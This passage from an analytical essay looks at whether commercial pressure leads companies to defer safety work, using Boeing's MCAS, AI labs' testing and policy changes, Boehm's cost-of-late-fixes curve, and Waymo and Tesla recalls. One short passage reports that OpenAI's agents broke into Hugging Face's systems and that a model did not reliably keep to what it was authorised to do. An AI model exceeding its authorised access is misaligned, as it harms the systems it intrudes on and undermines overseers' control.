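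Some of the committee's other evidence shows only that Boeing cared about its schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the chief project engineer received restricted stock options after the first flight. Many safe products have probably been developed with both. A factory supervisor warned in June 2018 that exhausted workers and late parts were damaging quality, but the MCAS fault was in the design, not the assembly.

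In May 2018 another employee complained that managers were going ahead with faulty training simulators and failing to see that "a delay would be less costly". The complaint bears directly on whether late work costs more, but it is one worker's opinion about simulators, given more than a year after the FAA certified the plane.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud. Both cases were narrower than the committee's account, and neither depended on whether Boeing had tested the aircraft enough. Still, the internal documents are strong evidence that commercial aims shaped decisions about MCAS and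 pilot training.

### Testing and promises at AI laboratories

No public investigator has examined whether AI laboratories skip safety tests under commercial pressure. The best-known evidence is a Financial Times article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), which reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, down from several months in earlier years. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week. The article's sources were eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said it had become less thorough as the company came under pressure to release models quickly.

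OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI didn't dispute in its reply that testing had become shorter, so the disagreement is about whether it had also become worse. OpenAI could have set a shorter deadline because of competition and met it through automation. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test might miss such capabilities, though automated tests might now find them in an afternoon. Eight sources are stronger evidence than one disgruntled employee, but they were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their account against OpenAI's test plans.

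Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version and publicly gave competition as a reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

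Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Tan's model rests on the same assumption, that the rival deploys no matter what anyone else does. The assumption may be correct, but a company that simply didn't want to fall behind would make the same argument, and the argument alone gives no way to tell the two cases apart.

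Anthropic itself linked the change in its safety commitment to competition, which is good evidence that competition can weaken such commitments. But the change was to what Anthropic promised to do in a future situation, and it doesn't by itself mean that the company skipped any test or safeguard.

### Companies that held back

Some companies have called off a launch because of a test result, but such decisions rarely appear in accident reports. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI could presumably have launched on time and promised a fix.

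The decision came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and after OpenAI paused some of its training. Another incident would probably have harmed OpenAI more than the same incident a year earlier. In the model of postponement, this is a higher L, the company's own loss from harm, which leads to more caution. The shelving is therefore evidence that competition doesn't always override caution, but it is consistent with competition pushing companies towards haste. The account of the shelving, like the story about shortened testing, rests on a press report and deserves the same caution.

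Waymo is the best example of slow expansion. It took eleven years to open driverless rides to the paying public, and it dropped systems that relied on a human driver before anyone had died using them. It competed for the same market as Uber and Cruise, but its parent company, Alphabet, could afford to fund it for years with little revenue. If Waymo was patient because it was under less pressure, its record supports the view that pressure makes companies hurry.

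Uber's rivals make a cleaner comparison because they were testing cars under the same competitive pressure. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, kept two people in each test car when Uber had cut down to one. Competition alone therefore can't explain Uber's choice. Cruise had its own serious crash five years after Uber's, so permanently classing companies as careful or careless doesn't work well either.

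### What failures alone can't show

The Uber, Cruise and Boeing cases are well known because something went wrong. Nearly every company developing a new vehicle or aircraft has rivals and deadlines, so an investigator who looks for commercial pressure after an accident will usually find it.

This proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 companies are developing autonomous systems, 80 of them under strong commercial pressure. We can compare a case where pressure has no effect on the risk of a serious accident with one where it triples that risk.

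| | Pressure has no effect | Pressure triples the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk under pressure | 5% | 6% |
| Accident risk without pressure | 5% | 2% |
| Expected accidents under pressure | 4 | 4.8 |
| Expected accidents without pressure | 1 | 0.4 |
| Share of accidents that involve pressure | 80% | 92% |

Investigators who studied three accidents would find pressure in all of them about 51 percent of the time in the first world, where pressure doesn't affect accidents, and 79 percent of the time in the second, where it does. After that finding, someone who began undecided between the two would be only about 61 percent confident that pressure mattered. To be more certain, they would need to know whether the companies that had no accident were also under pressure.

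Internal documents can connect commercial pressure to a particular decision, but there is little to compare them with. Engineers on every aircraft programme propose features that managers reject as too expensive, and nobody publishes the emails from programmes that turned out well. The Boeing documents show that cost and training were factors in the decisions, but they don't show what Boeing would have decided without competition from Airbus. It's hard to see, though, why Boeing would have been so anxious to avoid simulator training without that competition.

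Other causes can also lead companies to skip safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several from the economics literature. A company may lack the assets to pay for the harm it could cause, expect a government bailout, be close to insolvency, or have overconfident managers. The list is derived from theory and was not tested on accident records. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

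These causes would produce different patterns. A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careless whether or not it has rivals. That explanation fits a small start-up better than it fits Boeing or the General Motors-backed Cruise. Overconfident managers would also skip tests without a rival, because they expect to pass them. Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS failure looks partly like overconfidence. Uber's failure to enforce its own drug-testing policy looks more like bad management, since a few drug tests would hardly have delayed anything. If competition is the cause, safety work should shrink when a rival gets closer and recover when the rival leaves.

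### A comparison that would isolate pressure

The most convincing test would change the pressure on a company while leaving its managers, engineers and methods the same. Suppose a taxi company is preparing to open in two similar cities, and a rival unexpectedly announces a launch in one of them. Before the announcement, the company was completing 96 percent of its scheduled safety checks on time in both cities. Afterwards, it completes 95 percent in the city without the rival and 80 percent in the other. The rate fell by 1 point without the rival and by 16 with it, so the best estimate is that the announcement lowered the rate by 15 points. Neither poor management nor a missing method can explain the difference, because the company has the same managers and methods in both cities.

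Researchers would have to use the list of checks as it stood before the announcement, because a company in a hurry can delete a check from its plan instead of missing it, and the completion rate will then look fine. They would also need to check that the rival hadn't picked a city where testing was already going badly. And a company might move engineers from the quiet city to the contested one, which would hide some of the effect or even reverse it.

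This design is harder to apply to AI models, since a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. Researchers could instead use the date of a rival's surprise release. They would check whether the developer shortened the remaining work on a model that was halfway through testing on that date, compared with earlier models at the same stage. Days of testing would be a poor measure, however, for the reason OpenAI gave. It would be better to run the old, slow procedure and the new, fast one on the same model and count the dangerous capabilities that each finds. If the fast one finds just as many, the shorter schedule has not reduced safety, whatever the motive for it. At present, only developers and outside testers with access from them could do this.

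All of these comparisons need records from companies that haven't had an accident. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require every company testing driverless cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was voluntary at the time. If those reports included dated test plans and the reason for each cancelled test, researchers could compare Uber with the companies that kept two people in the car.

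## Does fixing a fault late cost more?

The accidents at Uber, Cruise and Boeing are evidence about whether companies put off safety work, but they don't show much about how much more effort it takes to fix a fault late. Software engineers have studied that question since the 1970s. They usually claim that a fault takes much more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues call this the delayed issue effect in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016).

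### Boehm's curve

The claim comes mainly from the American software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and made it famous with his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His data came from large systems at IBM, the defence contractor TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs.

Boehm's graph has the stages of a project along the bottom, from requirements through design, coding and testing to operation. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), the height of the curve shows the relative cost of fixing the same fault at different stages. For large projects, the cost rises about 100-fold before customers receive the software. The line for small projects is flatter. Twenty years later, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) said that fixing a problem after delivery was "often" 100 times more expensive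 than fixing it during requirements and design, but put the ratio at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems.

The usual explanation is that early mistakes spread. In a passage that Menzies and colleagues quote, the software writer Steve McConnell argued that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, dozens of wrong test cases and many pages of wrong user documentation. This probably also explains why the curve is steeper for large projects. A small project has less code and paperwork built on each requirement, and the few people who have to change it can talk to each other.

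The evidence behind the curve is hard to check because Boehm's sources did not publish their individual data points, and in some sources it is unclear whether "cost" means working time or money. The curve also compares different faults, so the ones fixed late may just have been harder to fix.

### Later support, and repetition that looks like support

The ratios grew as other writers repeated them. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) wrote that the highest ratios he had seen in print came from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio, who reported that requirements faults could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once they reached the field. In *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs*, McConnell gives the same figures for requirements or architecture errors corrected "late in the project". These are different claims, because a fault corrected late in a project may never reach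 a customer.

Another popular set of ratios, which also reaches 100, comes from a textbook by Roger Pressman. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about software engineering folklore, looked for the data behind them. According to a 2021 summary on Slashdot, Pressman took the ratios from course notes at the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", and later authors cited his textbook as if it were the research. Bossavit concludes in his notes, *Rubric*, that the institute was a corporate training programme and that any original data date from 1981 or earlier.

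The most substantial later support comes from NASA. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the cost of correcting a requirements error in systems such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. If correcting it during the requirements stage costs 1 unit, their estimates for later stages are:

| Stage at which engineers find the error | Cost of correcting it |
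|---|---|
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing | 7–16 |
| Integration and testing | 21–78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The study used three methods, one of which estimated the cost of errors in a hypothetical project. Its highest estimate of the cost of fixing an error during operation is more than fifty times its lowest, so it supports a large increase in cost but no particular figure.

Menzies and colleagues checked the nine earlier sources that the NASA paper listed for such ratios. Only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and four of the nine were fictitious examples. This weakens the NASA paper's claim to confirm a long line of research, but it doesn't refute the NASA team's own estimates.

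Some companies have reported similar figures. At workshops that Forrest Shull and colleagues organised, participants from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 1:137 and 1:117 between fixing faults early and fixing them after delivery on large projects, but did not supply the raw data. The Canadian telecoms company Nortel reported in 1995 that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system testing. These reports agree, but people who have heard for decades that late fixes cost 100 times more may partly be repeating that claim. When Menzies and colleagues asked a small group of software engineers about eleven supposed laws of their field, the engineers agreed most with the claim that requirements errors are most expensive to fix in production.

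### The largest test

Menzies, Shull and colleagues tested whether faults take more work to fix later, using 171 commercial projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. Developers recorded the stages at which each fault was introduced and removed, and logged their working time to the minute. The projects came from 45 organisations in six countries and ranged from banking software to medical devices. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median duration of 61 days.

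The paper defines "very much more" effort as a fix at one stage taking longer than fixes at all the earlier stages added together. If a fix takes 10 minutes at each of three stages, it must take more than 30 at the fourth. Effort that doubles at every stage meets this definition, but effort that rises by half at every stage doesn't, even though after six steps it would be 11 times as high as at the start. This strict definition had little effect on the results, because the statistical tests found hardly any reliable differences of any size.

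The researchers estimated the time per fault by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of faults removed in it. A 90-minute review that removed nine faults counts as 10 minutes per fault. This method can make late fixes look slow when they aren't. A test suite that takes ten hours to run adds 6 minutes per fault if it exposes 100 faults, but 2 hours per fault if it exposes 5. This error would exaggerate the delayed issue effect, so the failure to find that effect is more convincing. But averaging can also hide one fault that took very long to fix among several easy ones.

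The researchers grouped faults by the stage at which they arose and then compared fixing times at later stages, using only groups of at least 30 faults. They used the Scott-Knott procedure to find the split between groups that produced the largest difference. They accepted a split only if resampling the data showed, at 99 percent confidence, that chance did not explain the difference, and if fixes in one group took longer than fixes in the other in roughly 60 percent of random pairings.

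The table shows some of their results. Nine fixes in ten took no longer than the time at the 90th percentile.

| When the fault arose | Median fix, earliest stage measured | Median fix, system testing | 90th percentile, earliest stage | 90th percentile, system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 min | 11 min | 32 min | 46 min |
| Requirements | 13 min | 24 min | 42 min | 126 min |
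| Design | 11 min | 13 min | 37 min | 40 min |
| Coding | 10 min | 13 min | 35 min | 47 min |

Only one difference in the study passed the statistical tests. Faults from the planning stage took a median of 24 minutes to fix during unit testing, compared with 8 minutes during the requirements review. Even that is a threefold increase, far below Boehm's hundredfold increase.

The requirements row matters because requirements faults are the ones expected to spread. The published spread of the data implies that the upper quartile of fix times was at least 108 minutes for requirements faults found in system testing, and at most 33 minutes for those found in the requirements review. The statistical tests found no significant difference between the two groups, so this could be noise, but it is in the direction Boehm would have predicted.

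The paper offers five possible explanations for the result. The effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, or it may occur only on some projects or only on very large systems. Modern development methods that expect constant revision may have reduced it, as may modern tools that make large changes easier. The researchers present these as hypotheses and can't tell from their data which are correct. When they grouped similar projects together, the largest group contained only 17.

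### What the test could not cover

The study's records stop before delivery, so they include no fixes made after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies had reported large cost increases before delivery too, so their own data should have shown some. This is a good answer to Boehm's curve, but it leaves open whether fixes cost more after release, which is the question that matters most for deferred assurance. Release adds the costs of distributing the fix, interrupting customers and repeating approvals. Also, on a two-month project, even the latest fix comes only weeks after the mistake.

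The sample included 19 aviation projects and 15 medical device projects, but the researchers don't identify any of the systems as safety-certified. Fifteen projects held a certificate for following their development process properly. The researchers say they have no evidence for or against the effect in high-assurance software. They also ignored how serious each fault was, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

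All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method of planning, logging and reviewing work. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it, and two of the paper's four authors worked there. The authors argue that the process mostly records what a project does and changes it little. Yet Boehm and Basili reported that combining the process with the institute's training for individual developers could cut defects by a factor of ten or more at organisations that used ordinary methods. The teams in the study removed 44 percent of their faults before coding began. Late fixes may have been cheap partly because the teams had done so much early work.

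There is other evidence that a development method can change how long fixes take. Boehm and Basili report that when NASA used Cleanroom, a method that aims to keep faults out of the code, only 5 percent of fixes took more than an hour, compared with over 60 percent under the standard process.

One safety-critical project gives a more direct comparison. In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), Derek Jones plotted the time taken to fix 7,000 faults against the number of stages between the mistake and its detection. Fixing time rose roughly with the square root of that distance, so a fault found four stages after the mistake took about twice as long to fix as one found a single stage after. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes the collection containing these records as a subset of projects tracked under the same Team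 Software Process. Jones had to assume that all stages were equally far apart, and one project can't represent safety-critical software in general. Still, the increase he found is far smaller than Boehm's hundredfold increase.

Jones also points out that finding a fault early has its own cost. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document closely but happy to try a running program, and some coding mistakes appear only when engineers put the parts together. So even when a fault would be cheap to repair early, it can be expensive to find at that stage.

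### Local faults and design faults

These findings conflict less when local faults and design faults are considered separately. Engineers can correct a local fault within one part of the system, but a design fault lies in a decision that other parts depend on, so they have to change those parts as well.

Suppose a driverless car misreads a speed limit because of a wrong unit conversion. An engineer can correct one line, and the correction itself takes about as long late in the project as it would have early on. But if the car's sensors can't detect a low object close to the bumper, moving the sensors affects the bodywork, the wiring, the detection software and perhaps the value of the training data already recorded. All of these build up as the project goes on.

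Data from NASA's Johnson Space Center fit the first case. Certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, an increase of 25 percent. Walker Royce's study of a million-line missile-defence system is closer to the second case. Design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice the effort of changes made during implementation and testing. Within those later stages, the effort per change rose slowly.

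Royce's factor of two compares one kind of change with another, whereas a cost multiplier compares the same work done early and late. The factor suggests that design changes take more work than the other kind, but it doesn't show how much more work they take if a company postpones them.

Boehm credited the slow rise in the cost of fixes on Royce's project to the team's effort to remove risks from the architecture early. Boehm and Basili explain that good architecture confines most fixes to small, self-contained modules. A company that expected late fixes to be inexpensive without doing this early work would probably be disappointed.

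An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which 95 are local and take 1 hour each to fix early or 1.25 hours late. The other 5 are design faults that take 4 hours each to fix early or 200 late. Fixing everything early takes 115 hours, and fixing everything late takes about 1,119, almost ten times as long. But the median and 90th-percentile fix times rise by only 25 percent, because the design faults are the slowest 5 percent of fixes. A study that reported only those two figures would find only a small effect.

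Nobody has shown that real projects look like this, but Boehm and Basili's figures are consistent with it. They estimate that about 80 percent of avoidable rework comes from 20 percent of the defects. One major source of such rework is designing for normal conditions and then having to account for abnormal ones later, which breaks the architecture. This should worry developers of autonomous systems, since much of the safety of these systems depends on how they handle unusual situations.

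The cost studies support only the claim that some early design decisions are expensive to reverse, which is narrower than safety engineers' frequent claim that early decisions settle most of a system's safety. The studies measure the effort of fixing faults, and a local fault that takes little effort to fix can kill as many people as one that takes a lot. Menzies and colleagues suggest a reasonable division for an aircraft carrier, where the basic design may be too expensive to change but the software for a lift or a radar display can develop more freely if engineers have defined the interfaces well.

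### Approval and hardware

Official approval can greatly increase the work of fixing even a local fault. The time logs in the 2016 study cover finding, repairing and checking a fault, but a certified product may also need new evidence and a regulator's agreement. Suppose a repair takes 2 hours and the approval takes 500, however many repairs the new version contains. A single repair then takes 502 hours in total, but if the company combines 50 repairs in one version, the average falls to 12 hours each. Dangerous faults often can't wait for the next version the way maintenance can.

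These numbers are invented, and the studies discussed here don't separate the cost of re-certification from other costs. But Boeing's 2013 email about MCAS shows that the company expected certification to be burdensome enough to influence how it described the design. That burden also gives a company a reason to settle safety questions before its first approval, which it has to pay for anyway.

Hardware raises the cost in a different way, because someone has to change every unit. This is probably one reason the NASA multipliers are so much higher than those for web portals and banking systems. Stecklein and colleagues assumed a combined hardware and software system, and a satellite in orbit is among the hardest products to reach.

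The cost of a late fix also depends on whether the device is connected. Jones observes that many devices with built-in software have no suitable link to the outside world, so a fix may require customers to send them back or a technician to visit. An internet connection removes most of that expense but, he adds, it also tempts companies to ship before they have finished testing. In the earlier model of postponement, a connection lowers the multiplier, k, which makes delay more attractive. Cheap updates could therefore lead companies to defer more assurance while making each deferred piece cost less. A reader of Jones's post objected that secure updates aren't free, since a company has to develop a safe way of delivering them.

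### Does early quality pay for itself?

Comparing whole projects avoids the problem of matching early faults with late ones. Using data from 161 projects, Boehm and Basili estimate that highly dependable software costs about 50 percent more per instruction to develop than low-dependability software, after allowing for other differences. The saving comes in maintenance, since low-dependability software costs about 50 percent more to maintain than to develop, while highly dependable software costs about 15 percent less to maintain than to develop.

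They assume that development makes up 30 percent of a typical product's lifetime cost and maintenance 70 percent. With the development cost of low-dependability software set at 1, the weighted costs are

low dependability: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35

high dependability: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × (0.85 × 1.5) ≈ 1.34

Extra care at the start roughly pays for itself in engineering costs, which is far short of a hundredfold saving. The case for it is much stronger when failures are expensive to the owner. For a system such as commercial billing, where faults lead to lost sales and lawsuits, Boehm and Basili estimate that low-dependability software costs about three times as much to own. These results come from cost models of conventional software and depend on a long service life, so a product that its maker withdraws after a year might never recover the extra investment.

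### The exponential claim in AI safety

AI safety researchers still cite the old claim in its strong form. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends that AI companies adopt Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a structured method for finding hazards. Analysts using STPA map who or what controls each part of a system and work out how each command could become unsafe. Mylius answers the objection that this takes too many resources by referring to "a considerable body of evidence" that the cost of resolving defects rises exponentially through a product's life. The only source Mylius cites for this is a 2010 paper by Dawson and colleagues on adding software assurance to the development process.

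That citation supports the claim that the belief is common in software engineering, but it doesn't establish an exponential rise for AI systems. An exponential cost multiplies by a similar factor at every stage, whereas the 171 projects showed little increase and Jones's square-root curve flattens with distance. The NASA estimates do climb steeply, but they are for spacecraft and aircraft, which have physical parts that engineers can't update by sending out a file.

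A trial at Google gives Mylius better evidence for the recommendation. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of an existing service. They identified defects and judged that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Hindsight may have influenced their judgement, and they were assessing their own employer's trial. But the benefit they describe is fewer incidents, which a company could gain even if the defects cost no more to fix late.

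## What has it cost to repair driverless cars already in service?

Nobody has published the full cost of a late repair to a driverless car, but much is public about several of these repairs because US law requires vehicle makers to report safety defects. Under that law, a recall is a maker's formal declaration of a safety defect, which the maker must then fix. A software update can be enough. Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026, and none has so far required new parts. About four million Teslas have computers and cameras that are too weak for the unsupervised driving the company promised.

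A late repair has several kinds of cost, and most of the amounts are private.

| Cost | Waymo's software repairs | Tesla's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Private | Private, and Tesla has set no retrofit price |
| Repeated testing | Private, apart from some dates | Private |
| Lost service | Dates and places are public, lost fares are not | Buyers lack a feature they paid for |
| Regulatory and legal action | Filings, inquiries and bans are public, staff time and legal fees are not | A group claim is public, its eventual cost unknown |
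| Harm | Reported collisions and some traffic citations are public | Mainly buyers' money, amount unsettled |

Outsiders therefore can't calculate a cost multiplier for any of these repairs. They can see only which kinds of cost arose and roughly how long each lasted.

### The school-bus fault

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars also have software to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and this feature began to conflict with stopping for school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National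 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

Waymo repaired this fault quickly. The first known case was on 22 September. By the end of October, engineers had found the cause and a company safety committee had approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo finished installing it across the fleet on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but knew of no collisions from it. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools, although the authorities in Texas had asked it to.

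By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district's total is probably higher than Waymo's because Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this fault.

At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The hotfix may have worked as intended, since the car stopped and waited for an answer. But Waymo's safety case covers its remote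 staff as well as its software, so this was still a failure of the service Waymo had declared safe.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. It opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair on 17 November 2025.

The repair could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the inquiry came almost a year later. If schools were open for 37 weeks of that year and the weekly rate had not changed, about 80 percent of the incidents would have come after the repair. Even if the rate had fallen by three quarters, about half would have come after the repair.

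Waymo's reply to the inquiry weakens this defence. The company said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If the incidents also stopped in March, all those after the repair happened within about 14 school weeks. A majority of incidents in that period would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by little more than a third at most. The fleet was growing, so the rate per car fell further. Citations can also undercount incidents, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA could settle much of this by publishing the week and cause of each incident.

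The number of vehicles also varies from one document to the next:

| Date | What the number covers | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | An earlier recall, for software that Waymo began replacing in November 2024 | 1,212 |
| October 2025 | NHTSA's estimate when it first investigated the school-bus incidents | 2,000 |
| December 2025 | School-bus recall | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | Recall of cars able to drive on freeways without a driver | 3,871 |
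| November 2026 | Inquiry into the school-bus repair | 2,895 |
| November 2026 | Two further recalls, covering two generations of Waymo's system | 4,488 |

Most of the increase is due to fleet growth. The 2,000 was an estimate made before Waymo reported how many cars ran the faulty software. The 2,895 is harder to explain, since it should presumably match the 3,067 cars in the recall. Waymo may have retired 172 of them in the meantime, but neither the company nor NHTSA has said so.

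### The closed-freeway fault

Waymo has lost more service because of the freeway repairs. Fox News reported that the company began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. Five months later, its cars started driving into roadworks.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Twelve of the 13 cars made these errors on two days. Koopman and Widen described this danger of many identical cars making the same mistake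 at once.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June, 37 days after restricting it. By 29 June every driverless car had the update.

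The incidents resumed between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits on 6 November, but three more entered a coned-off area on 9 November. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

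On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The decision followed two incidents on 5 and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In one, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The department said that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

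Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The next day the company was still working on a permanent remedy for the freeway fault, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

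California will let the cars back once Waymo provides evidence that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, the company is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Part of the cost of the repair is therefore repeating supervised testing that Waymo had already paid for before it offered passengers freeway rides.

The lost fares are harder to estimate, because cars can still reach most destinations on slower roads. If Waymo lost 5 percent of its roughly 51,000 daily rides in California, at $20 each, it would lose about $51,000 a day, or $1.5 million in 30 days. Both the percentage and the fare are invented, and the sum leaves out other states and the value of freeways to a company trying to win airport trips and long commutes.

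The November failures may not have the same causes as those in May. Waymo filed a new recall and attributed the closed-lane fault to unusual circumstances. As with the school buses, a company can correct the exact mistake it found and still see its cars do the same dangerous thing for another reason. Engineers might fairly count that as a successful repair followed by a new fault, but a worker behind the cones faces the same danger either way. California's regulator addressed that danger by requiring proof of safe behaviour around construction zones in general.

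### Tesla's Hardware 3

From early 2019 to early 2023, Tesla fitted its cars with a computer and camera set called Hardware 3. It told buyers that every car had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, and charged up to $15,000 for the software package, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. Tesla planned to make the cars self-driving through remote updates after customers had bought them.

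On 22 April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that millions of Tesla cars with the Hardware 3 computer could not drive without human supervision (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive*, 2026). The main obstacle is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of memory. Hardware 3 has an eighth of the bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4. Larger driving models move more data for each decision, so a computer with too little bandwidth can't run them fast enough.

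Musk offered customers who had bought the package either a discounted trade-in for a newer car or a replacement computer, which also requires new cameras. He said ordinary service centres would be too slow for the work and that Tesla would need small factories in major cities, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and “Micro-Factories”*.

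Suppose a retrofit costs $1,000 a car, an invented figure. Retrofitting all four million of Tesla's Hardware 3 cars would cost $4 billion, and retrofitting a fifth of them $800 million. Retrofitting Waymo's 4,488 cars would cost about $4.5 million. Tesla can reduce its bill by waiting, since owners scrap or trade in some of the cars every year. In the model of postponement, that lowers q, the probability of having to pay later, though a Dutch group claim with 7,000 owners raises it.

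None of this is straightforward evidence about deferred assurance. Hardware 3 falls short in capability, and a car with an attentive driver doesn't become dangerous because it can't drive alone. Tesla has kept these cars under human supervision, so it has not deployed an unsupervised system in them and postponed the safety work. The episode also doesn't provide a cost multiplier, because nobody knows the price of the retrofit or what eight times the bandwidth would have cost in 2019.

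An early choice of hardware can limit later safety improvements. Tesla's older cars had stayed on one major version of the driving software since early 2025. In June 2026 the company began sending them a reduced version, made by training a smaller model to imitate the one in newer cars. Drivers still have to supervise the car. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the reduced version significantly improved safety. If he is right, drivers of the older cars went without at least some of that improvement for more than a year because their cars' computers were too weak for the normal updates.

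### Could tests before release have found the faults?

The school-bus fault is the one Waymo could most plausibly have caught. The law on stopping is clear, buses load children every school day, and Waymo can easily simulate encounters with them. If the fault appeared in one encounter out of 100, 300 simulated encounters would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing it. The release also changed the predictions that caused the fault, which was a good reason to repeat older tests. Waymo finished the release in summer, when few school buses run, so ordinary road testing was a poor substitute for simulation.

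Waymo may have run such simulations and missed the fault, in which case its testing was inadequate rather than deferred. Staged tests can also miss faults. A school transport official later lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour trial with two of its cars, and said that two or three more violations followed.

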